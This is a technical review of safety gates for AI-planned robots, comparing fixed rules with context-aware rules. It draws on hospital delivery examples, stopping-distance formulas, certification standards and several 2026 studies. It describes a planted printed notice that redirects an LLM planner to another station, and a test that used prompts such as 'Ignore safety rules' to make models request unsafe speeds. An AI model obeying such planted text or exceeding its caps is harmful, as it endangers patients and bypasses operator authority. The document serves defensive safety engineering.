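# Context-aware and fixed safety rules for robots: scene state, component health and caller identity

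## What a robot safety gate does and what it can know

A robot safety gate is software between whatever chooses a robot's actions and the controller that drives its motors. The gate checks each requested action and allows it, limits it (for instance, by lowering a speed) or refuses it before anything reaches the controller.

Robots have had safety limits for decades, but engineers mostly designed them for machines that did one job in one place. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes how people would program a robot, lock it in a metal cage and let it repeat its task forever. Shutting down at a predefined limit was often enough for such a robot because people could anticipate most of the risks, according to a researcher quoted in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026). Anticipating the risks is harder now. A hospital robot may use a language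 model as its planner, which turns "bring the medicine to the nurse" into a series of movements that nobody has reviewed in advance. People who build safety gates agree that something has to check those movements on the spot, but they disagree about what information the gate should use.

### From request to motion

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a hospital delivery robot that must carry a medicine package from a pharmacy desk to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. This section uses one step of such an errand as its example: driving down the corridor at 1.0 m/s, a slow walking pace.

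The errand starts with a caller, who might be a pharmacist, the hospital's task-management service or an automatic scheduler. The planner breaks the errand into steps. Planners express steps differently (one language model emits structured tool calls, another writes Python), so a translator first puts each step into a standard form: the type of action, the object, the start and destination, numbers such as speed, and the source of each value (its provenance). If a field is missing or ambiguous, Chepuri and Srivastava's design rejects the step or requests clarification rather than letting the translator guess.

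Safety gates differ in the verdicts they return. *ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) has two, allow and block, and sends a blocked request back to the language model with a reason so that the model can plan again. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) has four: allow, modify, deny and escalate to a human. For most purposes these reduce to allow, limit and refuse, since the robot doesn't carry out a request while it waits for a human's answer.

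If the gate allows the corridor request, the controller turns "1.0 m/s" into wheel commands and keeps correcting them as the robot rolls. The safety-rated layer below them consists of certified hardware and controllers, such as an emergency stop, that work independently of the gate. This layer takes no requests, and pressing the emergency stop button stops the motors whatever the planner requested or the gate allowed. A gate in ordinary software is a much weaker safeguard. Cardenas and colleagues call their speed bounds "enforced invariants, not formal safety certificates", and they leave collision avoidance to other layers.

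Some designs put the gate elsewhere, or use more than one. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that checks the spoken or typed command before any plan exists. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes two gates, one to screen plans and one to screen control commands. A plan shows what the robot is trying to do, though its details may change before the robot moves. A velocity command is exact but doesn't show what the movement is for.

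Wherever it sits, the gate does little good if requests can bypass it. Qin and colleagues prove that no request can bypass theirs, assuming that the execution software accepts commands only from the gate, and they found no bypasses in their simulation logs. On a real robot, somebody has to make sure that assumption holds. Cardenas and colleagues do part of this with an allowlist of the command channels that the language model may use, because a speed limit on one channel doesn't help if the model can move the robot through another.

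### Two kinds of rule

A fixed rule depends only on the requested action *a*, so it can be written as *g(a)*, and the same request always gets the same verdict. The operating policy that Cardenas and colleagues used on a small wheeled robot is a good example. It caps forward speed at 1.0 m/s and turning speed at 1.5 radians per second, and it includes the allowlist. The corridor request, which is exactly at the limit, passes every time.

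A context-dependent rule, *g(a, scene, health, caller, time)*, also reads live inputs at decision time. Each of these inputs has an everyday counterpart.

Scene state is the system's current record of the people, objects, places and operating modes around the robot. In Barez's kettle example, the tilt, the flow and the path of the spout are identical whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand.

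Health telemetry covers the robot's battery charge, motor temperature, sensor faults and the uncertainty in its position estimate. A safety gate can use this information to apply stricter limits when the robot's condition worsens, even if its surroundings haven't changed.

Caller identity is the authenticated person, service or agent whose authority backs the requested action. A nursery will hand a child over to a listed parent and refuse a stranger who asks in the same words. The caller isn't always the person at risk. In "bring the hot coffee to my daughter", a command that Obi and colleagues consider, the parent is the caller and the daughter, whose age the robot may not know, is part of the scene.

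Time is there partly because permissions expire (the medicine run ends at 14:30) and partly because readings age.

A rule's label is a poor guide to whether the rule is fixed or context-dependent. The software in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) has a force check with a limit in newtons, but the check reads no contact force. It multiplies the size of the requested movement by 15 and compares the result with the limit. The paper acknowledges that, because a speed cap has already trimmed the movement, the check is in effect a second velocity limit. It is therefore a fixed rule. The software of Cardenas and colleagues has fixed caps too, but it also has an optional guard that blocks forward motion when a laser scanner detects an obstacle within 0.35 m, which is a very simple context-dependent rule.

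### One request, several right answers

How much can context change the answer for a robot doing 1.0 m/s? Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a literature review by the founder of a company called STATE16, gives a stopping-distance formula that makes this concrete:

*stopping distance = v·τ + v² / (2b) + margin*

Here *v* is the speed, *τ* is the delay between sensing something and braking, and *b* is the deceleration the brakes can deliver. Or's worked example uses a delay of 0.25 s, braking of 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m. With those values, the delivery robot needs about 0.76 m to stop from 1.0 m/s.

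This request poses no problem in an empty corridor, but it is dangerous if a patient steps out 0.6 m ahead. A patient 0.9 m ahead is far enough away, unless the brakes fade to half their strength. The stopping distance then grows to about 1.08 m, and the same request becomes dangerous again. A gate that checks the scene but not the brakes would wrongly allow it. The gate should also refuse if a stranger sent the request to get the medicine out of the building, even when the corridor is empty and the brakes are healthy.

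A fixed rule that checks only the action must give the same verdict in every context. If an action is harmless in one context and harmful in another, the rule will be wrong in one of them, on any robot. It will either allow the harmful action, which is a missed hazard, or block the harmless one, which is a needless refusal. The rule's designer can only choose which of these errors it makes.

As an invented example, suppose the robot makes the corridor request 1,000 times in a month and 20 of those requests are dangerous. A rule that always allows the request misses all 20 hazards. A rule that always refuses it misses none but blocks 980 harmless trips, which makes the robot useless to the hospital. A context-dependent gate whose inputs reveal 18 of the 20 hazards misses 2, and needlessly blocks 30 harmless trips if it raises false alarms on them.

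This argument favours context-aware rules only if both sorts of situation actually occur. If a fence keeps patients out of the corridor, a fixed "always allow" rule may make hardly any errors. Factory cages served more or less the same purpose by keeping people away from robots.

A fixed rule can also limit an action rather than simply allow or refuse it. If the rule caps the robot at 0.3 m/s everywhere, the stopping distance on Or's values falls to about 0.30 m. With half-strength brakes it is 0.33 m, so the condition of the brakes makes little difference. But a 60 m corridor then takes 200 seconds instead of 60 on every trip, including the 980 that were fine. The cap also delays the delivery of medicine to the stranger but does not prevent it.

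### The gap between the corridor and the record of it

A context-dependent rule uses a record of the corridor, so it can separate the safe case from the dangerous one only if the two look different in that record. If a linen cart hides the patient from the camera, the inputs are the same as for an empty corridor, and so is the verdict. In that case the context-dependent rule does no better than the fixed one.

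Robots often act on incomplete or outdated information. In their survey *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out that a camera image can reveal an object's shape while leaving its mass, its friction and whether anything is touching it uncertain, and that the world keeps changing while the robot computes. In Or's definition, a "silent failure" occurs when the gate authorises an action although the true state of the world would not justify it, or although the evidence was too thin to tell. Nothing crashes and no alarm sounds. In Or's warehouse example, each component works correctly on the inputs it has, but an old map makes an aisle look clear. The planner proposes a shortcut through the aisle, a check on the wording of the instruction finds nothing malicious, and the low-level controller accepts the speed because it relies on the same old map.

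A gate can also verify some live inputs better than others. A caller can sign a request cryptographically, and forging a good digital signature is infeasible in practice. There is no equivalent cryptographic proof that "the corridor is empty". Chepuri and Srivastava acknowledge that the mathematical guarantees in their own design cover forged signatures and replayed permissions but not perception errors. A mission with a valid signature can still go wrong if the robot confuses two rooms.

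An input can be wrong because it is out of date (stale context) or because someone falsified it (spoofed context). The gate can at least detect a missing or invalid input, and it usually responds by refusing the action (failing closed). This is sensible, but any sensor glitch can then cause a needless refusal.

### Safe, authorised, compliant

People tend to use "safe" to mean three different properties of an action, and a gate can check any one of them without checking the others.

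Physical safety concerns injury and damage. Obi and colleagues take their definition from ISO 12100, an international standard on machinery, which defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk and describes how a hazard can lead to a hazardous situation and then to harm. A moving robot is a hazard, but it creates a hazardous situation only when a person is exposed to it. By this definition, physical safety depends on context, because you can't tell from the properties of an action whether anyone is near the robot.

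Authorisation concerns who has the right to have an action carried out. In Chepuri and Srivastava's hospital example, the robot's camera reads a printed notice that Station 101 is closed and everything should be delivered to Station 103. The notice may be genuine, out of date or planted. The language model treats it as a change of plan and produces a route to Station 103. The route involves no collision or speeding, so a gate that checks only physical safety would allow it, even though the operator authorised Station 101 and a printed notice has no authority to change that. Valid authorisation doesn't make an action physically safe either, since a patient may be in the robot's way even when a pharmacist has signed the request.

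Compliance means agreement with a written policy, which may cover nearly anything. Qin and colleagues give the example of an action that is acceptable in simulation but forbidden or subject to approval on a physical robot. If a hospital banned deliveries during quiet hours, a delivery at 3 a.m. would break the policy without endangering anyone. A more worrying case is a dangerous action that complies because the policy's author did not anticipate the situation. Obi and colleagues criticize formal checking in general for catching only what the engineer thought to check for.

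When a paper reports that a gate blocked some percentage of "unsafe" actions, the result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the three was measured. Scene state and health telemetry mostly bear on physical safety, and caller identity mostly on authorisation, so a gate that is excellent at one could be useless at the other.

### Three views

On one view, the gate should use only fixed rules. They will sometimes be wrong, but in ways engineers can work out beforehand, and no faulty sensor or forged message can change what the rules allow.

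A second camp wants deterministic rules over live inputs. The gate checks the scene, the robot's health and the caller against conditions that people wrote in advance, so the same inputs always produce the same verdict. Barez, who wants safety layers "that don't depend on the AI being right", asks for zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. Enforcing these zones requires live input, because people move and the system has to keep locating them.

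The third view is that nobody can write all the conditions in advance, so an AI model should interpret the scene. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) starts with a hallway much like the hospital's, where a robot should drive differently depending on whether the hallway is crowded, empty or the site of an emergency. The system gives camera images to a vision-language model (one that takes in both pictures and text), which works out the rules for that place as the robot moves. For example, the model turns a wet-floor sign into an instruction to keep away from the floor around it, although no programmer had listed wet-floor signs.

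Actual systems mix these approaches. Ravichandran and colleagues enforce the model's rules with conventional control mathematics, and Obi and colleagues use a language model to list the hazards and a deterministic procedure to make the decision. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2026) calls for guardrails that are both layered and aware of context. Much of the disagreement is about which layer's decision should be final when layers conflict.

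## The case for fixed rules

Fixed rules are predictable, and someone can prefer them for that reason even after accepting everything about the corridor example. Functional-safety engineers, who design systems such as emergency shutdowns for chemical plants, have long thought this way. Their general standard, IEC 61508, covers safety systems built from electrical and electronic parts, including software.

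Lundteigen explains in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, that the standard allows much less in a safety system than in an ordinary control system so that the safety system stays simple enough for engineers to verify its functions fully. Lundteigen adds that the system must behave as specified every time it is needed, because unexpected behaviour can cause confusion and make a dangerous situation worse.

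A fixed rule's only input is the request, so testers can try every kind of request that the rule distinguishes. It doesn't use a camera, so its timing is predictable and nobody can fool it with a false sign or a covered lens. After an accident, an auditor can run the logged request through the same rule and get the same verdict. With a context-dependent rule, the auditor would also need the exact readings the rule used at that moment.

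Functional-safety engineers use sensors even when the rule is fixed. The IEC (2022), which publishes a functional-safety standard, gives the example of equipment carrying a patient. If its speed exceeds a set value, a valve closes and brings it to a safe stop. The threshold is fixed, but the function needs a speed measurement. Functional-safety practice therefore supports limiting a rule to a few well-understood inputs, but not removing inputs altogether.

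### How ROSClaw checks a command

ROSClaw, the system by Cardenas and colleagues with the 1.0 m/s cap, connects a language model to a robot that runs ROS 2, widely used open-source robot software. The model acts by calling tools, for example to send a velocity, set a navigation goal or take a picture. A piece of code called a hook intercepts every call before it runs and checks it against the allowlist. If the call is a direct velocity command, the hook also checks the forward and turning speeds against their limits. It then logs the decision. A separate emergency-stop command halts the robot regardless of what the model is doing.

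The speed limits apply only to direct velocity commands. If the model instead sends a navigation goal, such as "drive to Station 101", the gate checks that the model may use the navigation interface, but the navigation software sets the speed, so a limit must be configured there too.

Cardenas and colleagues tested how often language models request something outside the policy. They wrote ten prompts intended to provoke this, including "Ignore safety rules" and "Go as fast as you can", and ran each ten times with each of four models on a small wheeled robot. They counted a prompt as an out-of-policy attempt if the gate blocked at least one call.

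| Model | Prompts with a blocked call (out of 100) | Mean blocked calls per prompt | Median speed requested when over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 0.18 | 1.22 × limit |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 | 0.32 | 1.28 × limit |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31 | 0.78 | 1.44 × limit |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43 | 1.21 | 1.57 × limit |

The gate blocked about 250 calls in total, and no out-of-policy action reached the robot. A defender of fixed rules would conclude from the table that the gate worked equally well with all four models. A hospital could switch to a much less cautious model, and the cap on direct velocity commands would not change. The ranking of the models matters less. The gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude could be chance at this sample size, and Cardenas and colleagues present the figures as an illustration of their method rather than a durable ranking.

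But the test didn't measure harm. It counts a request for 1.2 m/s in an empty hall as an attempt, but not a request for 0.9 m/s towards somebody's legs. The refusals also caused problems in a separate set of ordinary tasks, where 19% of the failures came from models that kept repeating a blocked command unchanged. ROSClaw has no automatic way to break that loop.

### What a perfect score means

*AEROS* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports a perfect score on a different kind of test. AEROS is robot software that packages skills as installable modules, like apps on a phone. Each module declares the permissions it needs, and the software checks every skill request against those permissions and the operator's rules.

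The test used a simulated robot arm and 18 types of valid and invalid request. The invalid ones included requests for a forbidden tool (a knife), for skills with a high risk rating, for skills that didn't exist, and for a dumpling-making skill while the robot was running its table-cleaning module. The test ran each type 100 times, for a total of 1,800 checks. The gate blocked every invalid request and refused no valid ones, and each check took less than 0.01 ms. With the gate switched off, every invalid request went through.

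Qin and colleagues call the result "deterministic by construction", because the gate consists entirely of rules and the 100% follows from them. The test was meant to verify that the software implements the rules correctly. It was worth running because a test like this could catch mistakes that are easy to make, such as reversing a comparison or leaving one route unchecked.

If the verdict depends only on the request, repeating a request type adds almost no information after the first run. The test is therefore closer to 18 observations than to 1,800, and its result doesn't establish an error rate below 1 in 1,800. The test also can't show that the rules are good. If somebody gave a dangerous skill a low risk rating, the gate would allow that skill 100 times out of 100, and the test would mark every verdict as correct.

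Still, defenders of fixed rules can claim more than a low error rate. The configuration that Qin and colleagues tested had 12 skills and 6 rules, so an engineer could check every pairing by hand and leave no untested cases, at least in the rules themselves.

### The certification argument

Suppose the hospital adds one live input to its gate, a camera that reports whether the corridor is clear. The engineers have to test the rule with both values and analyse how the camera can fail. Each further yes-or-no input doubles the number of combinations, so ten inputs give 1,024 for every type of request.

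The failure analysis is the harder part. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by "safety integrity level", or SIL. At SIL 2, a function that is rarely needed must fail less than 1% of the times it is needed. As Lundteigen explains, engineers calculate this figure for the whole chain, from the sensor through the logic to whatever stops the machine. When the failure probabilities are small, their sum is roughly the total. In an invented example, if the logic fails 0.1% of the time and the brakes 0.5%, the total is 0.6%, which is within SIL 2. Adding a sensor that fails 0.5% of the time raises the total to 1.1%, which exceeds the 1% limit.

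The standard also takes into account how well engineers understand each part. Lundteigen contrasts simple devices, whose failure modes are well known, with complex ones, which usually include smart sensors. In one of her examples, a SIL 2 function protects a tank from overpressure. The pressure sensor is a complex device, and 85% of its failures are either safe or detected. That percentage is too low for a single sensor, so the designers have to add a second. A simple sensor could do the job alone even if only 75% of its failures were safe or detected. A camera whose images go through a neural network is much harder to analyse than either kind of sensor.

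The work also continues after installation. Replacing a sensor with one that has a different measuring range may mean redoing part of the hazard analysis. Changing a threshold may too, so fixed rules don't avoid this work entirely.

### Testing the rule separately from its inputs

The number of combinations is not a serious obstacle. Testers can disconnect the camera, feed the gate simulated answers and run through every combination automatically. At the speed of the AEROS check, 1,024 combinations would take about a hundredth of a second. Twenty inputs give just over a million combinations, which would take about ten seconds. A small deterministic evaluator tested like this is as predictable as a fixed rule, and an auditor can reproduce its verdicts if the log includes the inputs. (This assumes that the inputs reduce to yes or no and that the rule doesn't remember earlier requests. A rule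 with memory needs tests on sequences too.)

Testing the evaluator cannot show whether its inputs are true, so the perception chain has to meet a safety standard as well. This is established practice for simple sensors. Universal Robots, which makes robot arms, for example, gives its arms a certified stop function that light curtains and safety scanners can trigger.

Cameras are more difficult, and Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, made an attempt with inexpensive hardware. They used a language model only at the design stage, to help turn ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, into a condition that a program can check:

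*distance to person ≥ maximum speed × signal delay + 1.5 × braking distance*

While the robot is running, a neural network finds people in the camera image and an ordinary program calculates their distance. The robot slows down if somebody comes near and stops if they enter the inner zone. Two identical circuit boards each run the whole process independently and monitor each other, so one can carry on if the other fails.

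Huang and colleagues measured the delay between image and decision over 10,000 cycles, in scenes with one worker, a partly hidden worker and several workers. The average was 35 to 40 ms depending on the scene, and the longest delay was 57.66 ms, during which a robot moving at 1.0 m/s covers less than 6 cm. They treat this as an upper bound, but the measurements don't rule out a longer delay.

In tests with deliberate faults, the system detected a frozen AI processor in about 2 ms and a drop in supply voltage in 38 ms. Detecting a sensor fault took just over 2 seconds because the designers had set a 2-second threshold to avoid false alarms from brief noise. At 1.0 m/s, the robot would travel about 2 m in that time. The other board is meant to provide protection during the delay, but it can do so only if the same problem hasn't also affected its sensing.

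The experiment is decent evidence that cheap hardware can make fast decisions and handle the failure of a single board. The paper doesn't report how often the detector misses someone, so the experiment doesn't show that the camera sees people reliably. Huang and colleagues claim only a practical path towards certification.

The neural network could be an obstacle on that path. Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as not permitting AI. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, describes the standard as somewhat softer, listing AI as "not recommended" above SIL 1. Lundteigen adds that a 2024 document from the international standards bodies sets out some ways forward, and that work has begun on turning it into a formal standard.

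Another weakness of the certification argument is that a SIL figure covers only the function that engineers specified. A speed cap that doesn't depend on detecting patients can't fail to detect them, so missed patients don't appear in its failure rate. Adding a camera with a 5% miss rate would make the calculated reliability look very poor, even if the robot hit far fewer people as a result. Defenders of fixed rules can fairly demand that somebody measure the miss rate, but they can't treat having no sensor as equivalent to a miss rate of zero.

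### What a single cap costs

The main drawback of a fixed cap is that it must either be strict enough for the worst context or allow harm there. The 1.0 m/s cap in ROSClaw allows some harm, since a robot at that speed can't stop in time to avoid the patient who steps out 0.6 m ahead.

A cap of 0.8 m/s is just low enough for that patient under Or's stopping-distance formula, with the same values as before. If the brakes might have faded to half their strength, the cap must be about 0.62 m/s. If the patient might also step out at 0.4 m, it must be 0.4 m/s, and the robot then takes 150 seconds to travel the 60 m corridor instead of 60. The formula includes a margin of 0.2 m, so if a patient could step out closer than that, no speed above zero is low enough. The designer therefore has to stop lowering the cap at some point and accept the remaining hazards.

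Factories avoid much of the lost time by applying their lowest speed cap only when they need it. DGUV's *Industrial robots*, guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, gives 250 mm/s as the reduced speed for an operating mode called T1, and recommends a lower speed where the robot could crush someone. An operator selects the mode with a switch, so the cap is a simple context-dependent rule, but the switch is a far more dependable input than a camera. Speed and separation monitoring extends the idea by adjusting a robot's speed to its distance from people. Hospitals can't simply adopt the factory rules, because ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the current standard for industrial robots, excludes healthcare robots and service robots in places open to the public.

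A fixed limit has very little downside when it forbids something nobody would want. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* describes upper and lower limits on the position of each joint. If an installer sets these limits to exclude only positions where the arm would strike its own mounting, they will never block useful work.

A fixed limit can also allow less demanding safety functions if the robot is too weak to do much damage. Axelent, a company that sells machine guards, describes a class of industrial robots with tight limits on weight, force and speed. Contact with one may hurt but shouldn't injure, so the robot's safety functions need to reach SIL 1 rather than SIL 2. But this depends on the tool at the end of the arm, since even a light, slow arm can injure someone if it is holding a knife.

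## The case for live scene and health readings

A speed rule based on the measured distance to the nearest person avoids much of the slowdown caused by a single low cap. It can allow 1.0 m/s while the corridor is empty and less when somebody comes close. The best precedent is in factories, where functional-safety engineers have accepted such a rule for years.

### Speed and separation monitoring

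Speed and separation monitoring lets a robot and a person share a space as long as they stay a minimum distance apart. ISO's technical specification *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (ISO/TS 15066, 2016) has a separate clause on the method.

That document only supplemented the main standard for industrial robots. In *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the old and new texts and found that the distance formulas had moved into the main standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025). The formulas are now in a "normative" annex, so anyone who uses the method must follow them to comply. Another normative annex sets minimum reliability levels for safety functions.

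This weakens the certification argument for fixed rules, since a binding safety standard now tells engineers how to use a live input.

The standard still doesn't cover hospitals, although ISO's 2016 specification notes that its principles can be useful in other areas of robotics. A hospital can therefore use the formula but can't claim compliance on that basis.

### The distance formula, term by term

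*Safe physical HRI* is one of several robotics papers that write the formula out. As *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives it, the minimum distance is

*S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r*

As an invented example, suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while it drives towards them at 1.0 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 s to react and another 0.3 s to brake, covering 0.15 m while braking. A single margin of 0.2 m replaces the last three terms.

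| Term | What it covers | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *S_h* | The person's movement until the robot has stopped | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.3 s) = 0.64 m |
| *S_r* | The robot's movement before it starts braking | 1.0 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.10 m |
| *S_s* | The robot's movement while braking | 0.15 m |
| *C + Z_d + Z_r* | How far a body part can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it, plus the errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | 0.20 m |
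| *S_p* | Minimum distance | 1.09 m |

More than half of the total comes from the person's movement. With better brakes, the robot travels less and the person also has less time to walk into it.

Or's stopping-distance formula left out the person's movement, so it assumed the patient steps out and then stands still. With Or's weaker brakes and longer delay, the delivery robot needed 0.76 m to stop from 1.0 m/s. If the patient keeps walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, the robot needs about 2.16 m.

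Engineers use 1.6 m/s as a default when nothing measures the person's speed, according to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021). A system that does measure it can use a shorter distance for a slower person. At 0.8 m/s, the total in the example falls from 1.09 m to 0.77 m. The shorter distance is a little risky, since the person may speed up a moment later.

The default can also be too low. A child running at 3 m/s would cover 1.2 m before the robot stopped, which raises the total to 1.65 m. This rarely happens in a factory staffed by adults, but it could in a children's ward.

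### What slowing down buys

A slower robot needs less time to brake, so almost every part of the distance shrinks. These figures assume that reaction time and braking force stay the same.

| Robot speed | Time to brake | Person's movement | Robot's movement | Margin | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.30 s | 0.64 m | 0.25 m | 0.20 m | 1.09 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.15 s | 0.40 m | 0.09 m | 0.20 m | 0.69 m |
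| 0.25 m/s | 0.075 s | 0.28 m | 0.03 m | 0.20 m | 0.51 m |
| Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 0.16 m | Almost 0 | 0.20 m | 0.36 m |

A gate can also use the formula in reverse, to calculate the highest speed allowed at the measured distance. With a person approaching and 0.9 m away, the robot may drive at about 0.77 m/s. At 0.6 m the limit is about 0.37 m/s, and below 0.36 m the robot has to stop. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) treats the requirement this way, as a maximum speed toward the person.

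Simpler versions use zones. The same paper describes three: the robot runs at full speed while the person is in the outer zone, slows down when they enter the middle one and stops when they reach the inner one. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) replaces the middle step with a ramp. A laser scanner measures the distance *d* to the nearest person, and the robot's speed rises in a straight line from zero at the inner boundary *d₀* to normal at the outer boundary *d₁*:

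*speed = normal speed × (d − d₀) / (d₁ − d₀)*

With boundaries at 0.36 m and 1.09 m, the delivery robot would drive at 0.33 m/s when somebody is 0.6 m away, slightly below what the full formula allows. An engineer can check with a few lines of algebra that the ramp stays at or below the formula's limit at every distance between the boundaries. The simpler rule therefore makes the robot a little slower without making it less safe.

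All of this depends on the numbers engineers enter. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* gives an example of an arm with a maximum speed of 5 m/s, a reaction time of 4 ms, a stopping time of 0.1 s and a stopping distance of 50 mm. It calculates a minimum distance of 0.236 m between the arm and a person, before adding the intrusion distance and the error in the person's position. But an arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s in 0.1 s travels 250 mm, not 50 mm, which would raise the minimum distance to about 0.44 m. Perhaps the arm never moves that fast in practice, or brakes hardest at the start. A designer should measure the stopping distance at the highest speed the gate will allow.

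Speed and separation monitoring also needs very little understanding of the scene. A laser scanner measures how far away something is, and the robot can treat everything as a person. It will waste a few seconds slowing down for a linen cart, but it won't mistake a patient for a cart and hit them. This avoids the hardest part of perception, though it only works when distance is what makes the action dangerous.

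### Choosing rules from what is in view

Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CSF*, point out that kicking a ball and kicking a person can require nearly the same body movement. They work with humanoid robots that use a motion generator, an AI model that turns a written command such as "throw a forward punch" into a whole-body movement. That movement can be smooth and physically possible but still aimed at a person.

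The Contextual Safety Filtering method starts from rules that people write in ordinary language. Each rule names an unsafe behaviour and who or what the rule protects. The tests used six rules, of which four concerned violence against people, one protected children and one protected animals.

A rule becomes active when the command resembles a description of something unsafe or when the camera detects something the rule protects. For example, the rule against punching people becomes active when a person is in view, even if the command is "punch the wall". The software compares the words using a text encoder, a model that places phrases with similar meanings close together, so nobody has to list "nurse", "visitor" and every other word for a person.

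If no rule is active, the movement goes ahead unchanged. Otherwise, the filter has to decide how far the movement leans towards the forbidden behaviour. For each rule, the motion generator produces two reference movements: an example of the unsafe behaviour and a safe alternative. The software stores every movement as a list of numbers, so you can picture each one as a point in space. The filter then calculates a margin:

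*m = −(x − x_safe) · (x_unsafe − x_safe) / |x_unsafe − x_safe|*

Here *x* is the proposed movement, and the dot multiplies two lists item by item and adds the results. The margin *m* shows how far along a line from the safe movement to the unsafe one the proposed movement lies, and it is negative towards the unsafe end. The filter then searches for the closest movement whose margin is at least zero.

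Real movements take many numbers to describe, but this example uses two. The safe reference is at (0, 0), the unsafe one at (10, 0) and the proposed movement at (6, 3). The margin is −6, and the closest acceptable movement is (0, 3). The filter removes the part that resembles a strike and keeps the rest. For three of the four motion generators they tested, Yang and colleagues also pulled the result towards the safe reference. Pulling it halfway would give (0, 1.5) here, which discards more of the original movement.

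Yang and colleagues prove that an acceptable correction always exists, even when several rules are active, because the safe reference satisfies all of them at once. The version they ran relaxes the rules slightly to keep the calculation stable, which leaves a small violation of known size. The proof covers only the margin, so whether a movement with a margin of zero is harmless to a real person depends on how well the two reference movements capture the difference between safe and unsafe.

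### How much danger the filter removed

The main test paired 28 unsafe commands with harmless versions, such as a walk without the strike. Yang and colleagues ran every command three times in each of two scenes, one with a protected person or animal and one without, then repeated the runs with the filter switched off. That produced 672 clips for each of the four motion generators, or 2,688 in total. Within each comparison, the command and the random seed stayed the same, so any difference between the clips came from the filter or the scene.

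Clips were counted as dangerous if they contained sustained bursts of fast, extended limb movement, with the threshold set in advance from the harmless unfiltered clips. The measure doesn't use the filter's own margin, which is a good choice because a filter will nearly always look successful on the quantity it is designed to improve.

The filter cut the rate of danger events to a tenth of the unfiltered rate with three of the generators, and to a fifth with the fourth, ECHO. These are large reductions, but a robot that still makes a tenth of its dangerous movements toward people isn't ready for a ward. The measure counts fast movements rather than injuries or contacts.

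The software activated the intended rule in every unsafe case and left it inactive in every matching allowed scene. These clips used no camera, and the researchers declared what was in the scene, so the result shows only that the software can match a label such as "person" to the right rule. The test didn't measure how often a camera would produce that label when a person is standing in poor light or half behind a door.

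The filter's effect on harmless movements is harder to judge. Between 88% and 100% of them counted as preserved, but a clip could qualify by moving closer to its safe counterpart, even if the filter had changed it noticeably. A second measure puts the unfiltered movement at 0 and standing still at 1. On that scale, the filter's effect ranged from 0.21 for a generator called Kimodo to 0.64 for one called MotionHiFlow. The filter works better when the generator's internal numbers clearly separate striking from not striking, so a hospital couldn't assume that results for one generator apply to another.

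Yang and colleagues then tried the system on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, this time with a camera supplying the list of what was in view. The robot punched when the target was a pillar and nobody was in view. It did not complete the punch when the command named a person, or when the command named the pillar but the camera detected somebody.

In one trial, a person came into view after the robot had begun a permitted strike. The updated list activated the rule that protects people. The software checked the rest of the movement, found that it broke the rule and replaced it with a safe continuation, so the robot didn't finish the strike.

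A gate that checked the command only once, before the movement started, could not have done this. The trial is good evidence that live scene readings can change an action halfway through. It provides little evidence about reliability, because Yang and colleagues don't report how many times they tried it, how often it worked or how long the robot took to react. The robot always reacts with some delay, because the software keeps a short stretch of the old movement while it blends in the new one.

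The filter also ignores how far away a person is, which speed and separation monitoring takes into account. A rule becomes active whenever a person is in view, even at the far end of the room, so the filter may block a kick that could not hit anyone. It doesn't control the robot's path across the floor either, so the robot could stop punching and still walk into the person. A laser scanner measures where somebody is but doesn't identify them, so a robot working near patients would need both the scanner and the filter.

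People wrote the rules and the correction is ordinary mathematics, but a learned model produces the labels. The method is therefore only partly an example of deterministic rules applied to measured inputs, and the measurement is probably its weakest part.

### When the robot itself has changed

Worn brakes matter even more when the person is moving too. If the brakes in the separation example fade to half their strength, the robot needs 0.6 s and 0.30 m to stop. The person covers 1.12 m in the meantime, and the minimum distance rises from 1.09 m to 1.72 m. The gate therefore needs current braking figures rather than those from installation.

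Poor localisation has a similar effect on rules about places. Suppose the gate keeps the robot at least 1 m from a staircase marked on a map. If the robot's position estimate could be wrong by 1.2 m, the robot may already be at the top step when the map shows it 1 m away. The gate should add the possible error to the keep-out distance, or slow the robot until it has a better estimate. The distance to a nearby person is less of a problem, because the robot's scanner can measure it without a map.

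Faults also change which response is safest. Stopping is usually a good response when a factory arm has a problem, but it may not be if the arm is holding a heavy tray when one of its motors overheats. Holding the tray still can keep the motor under load, so the motor may keep heating up, and cutting the power might drop the tray unless the joint has a brake. The best response may be to lower the tray slowly and then stop. The gate has to allow that movement while blocking any new lifts.

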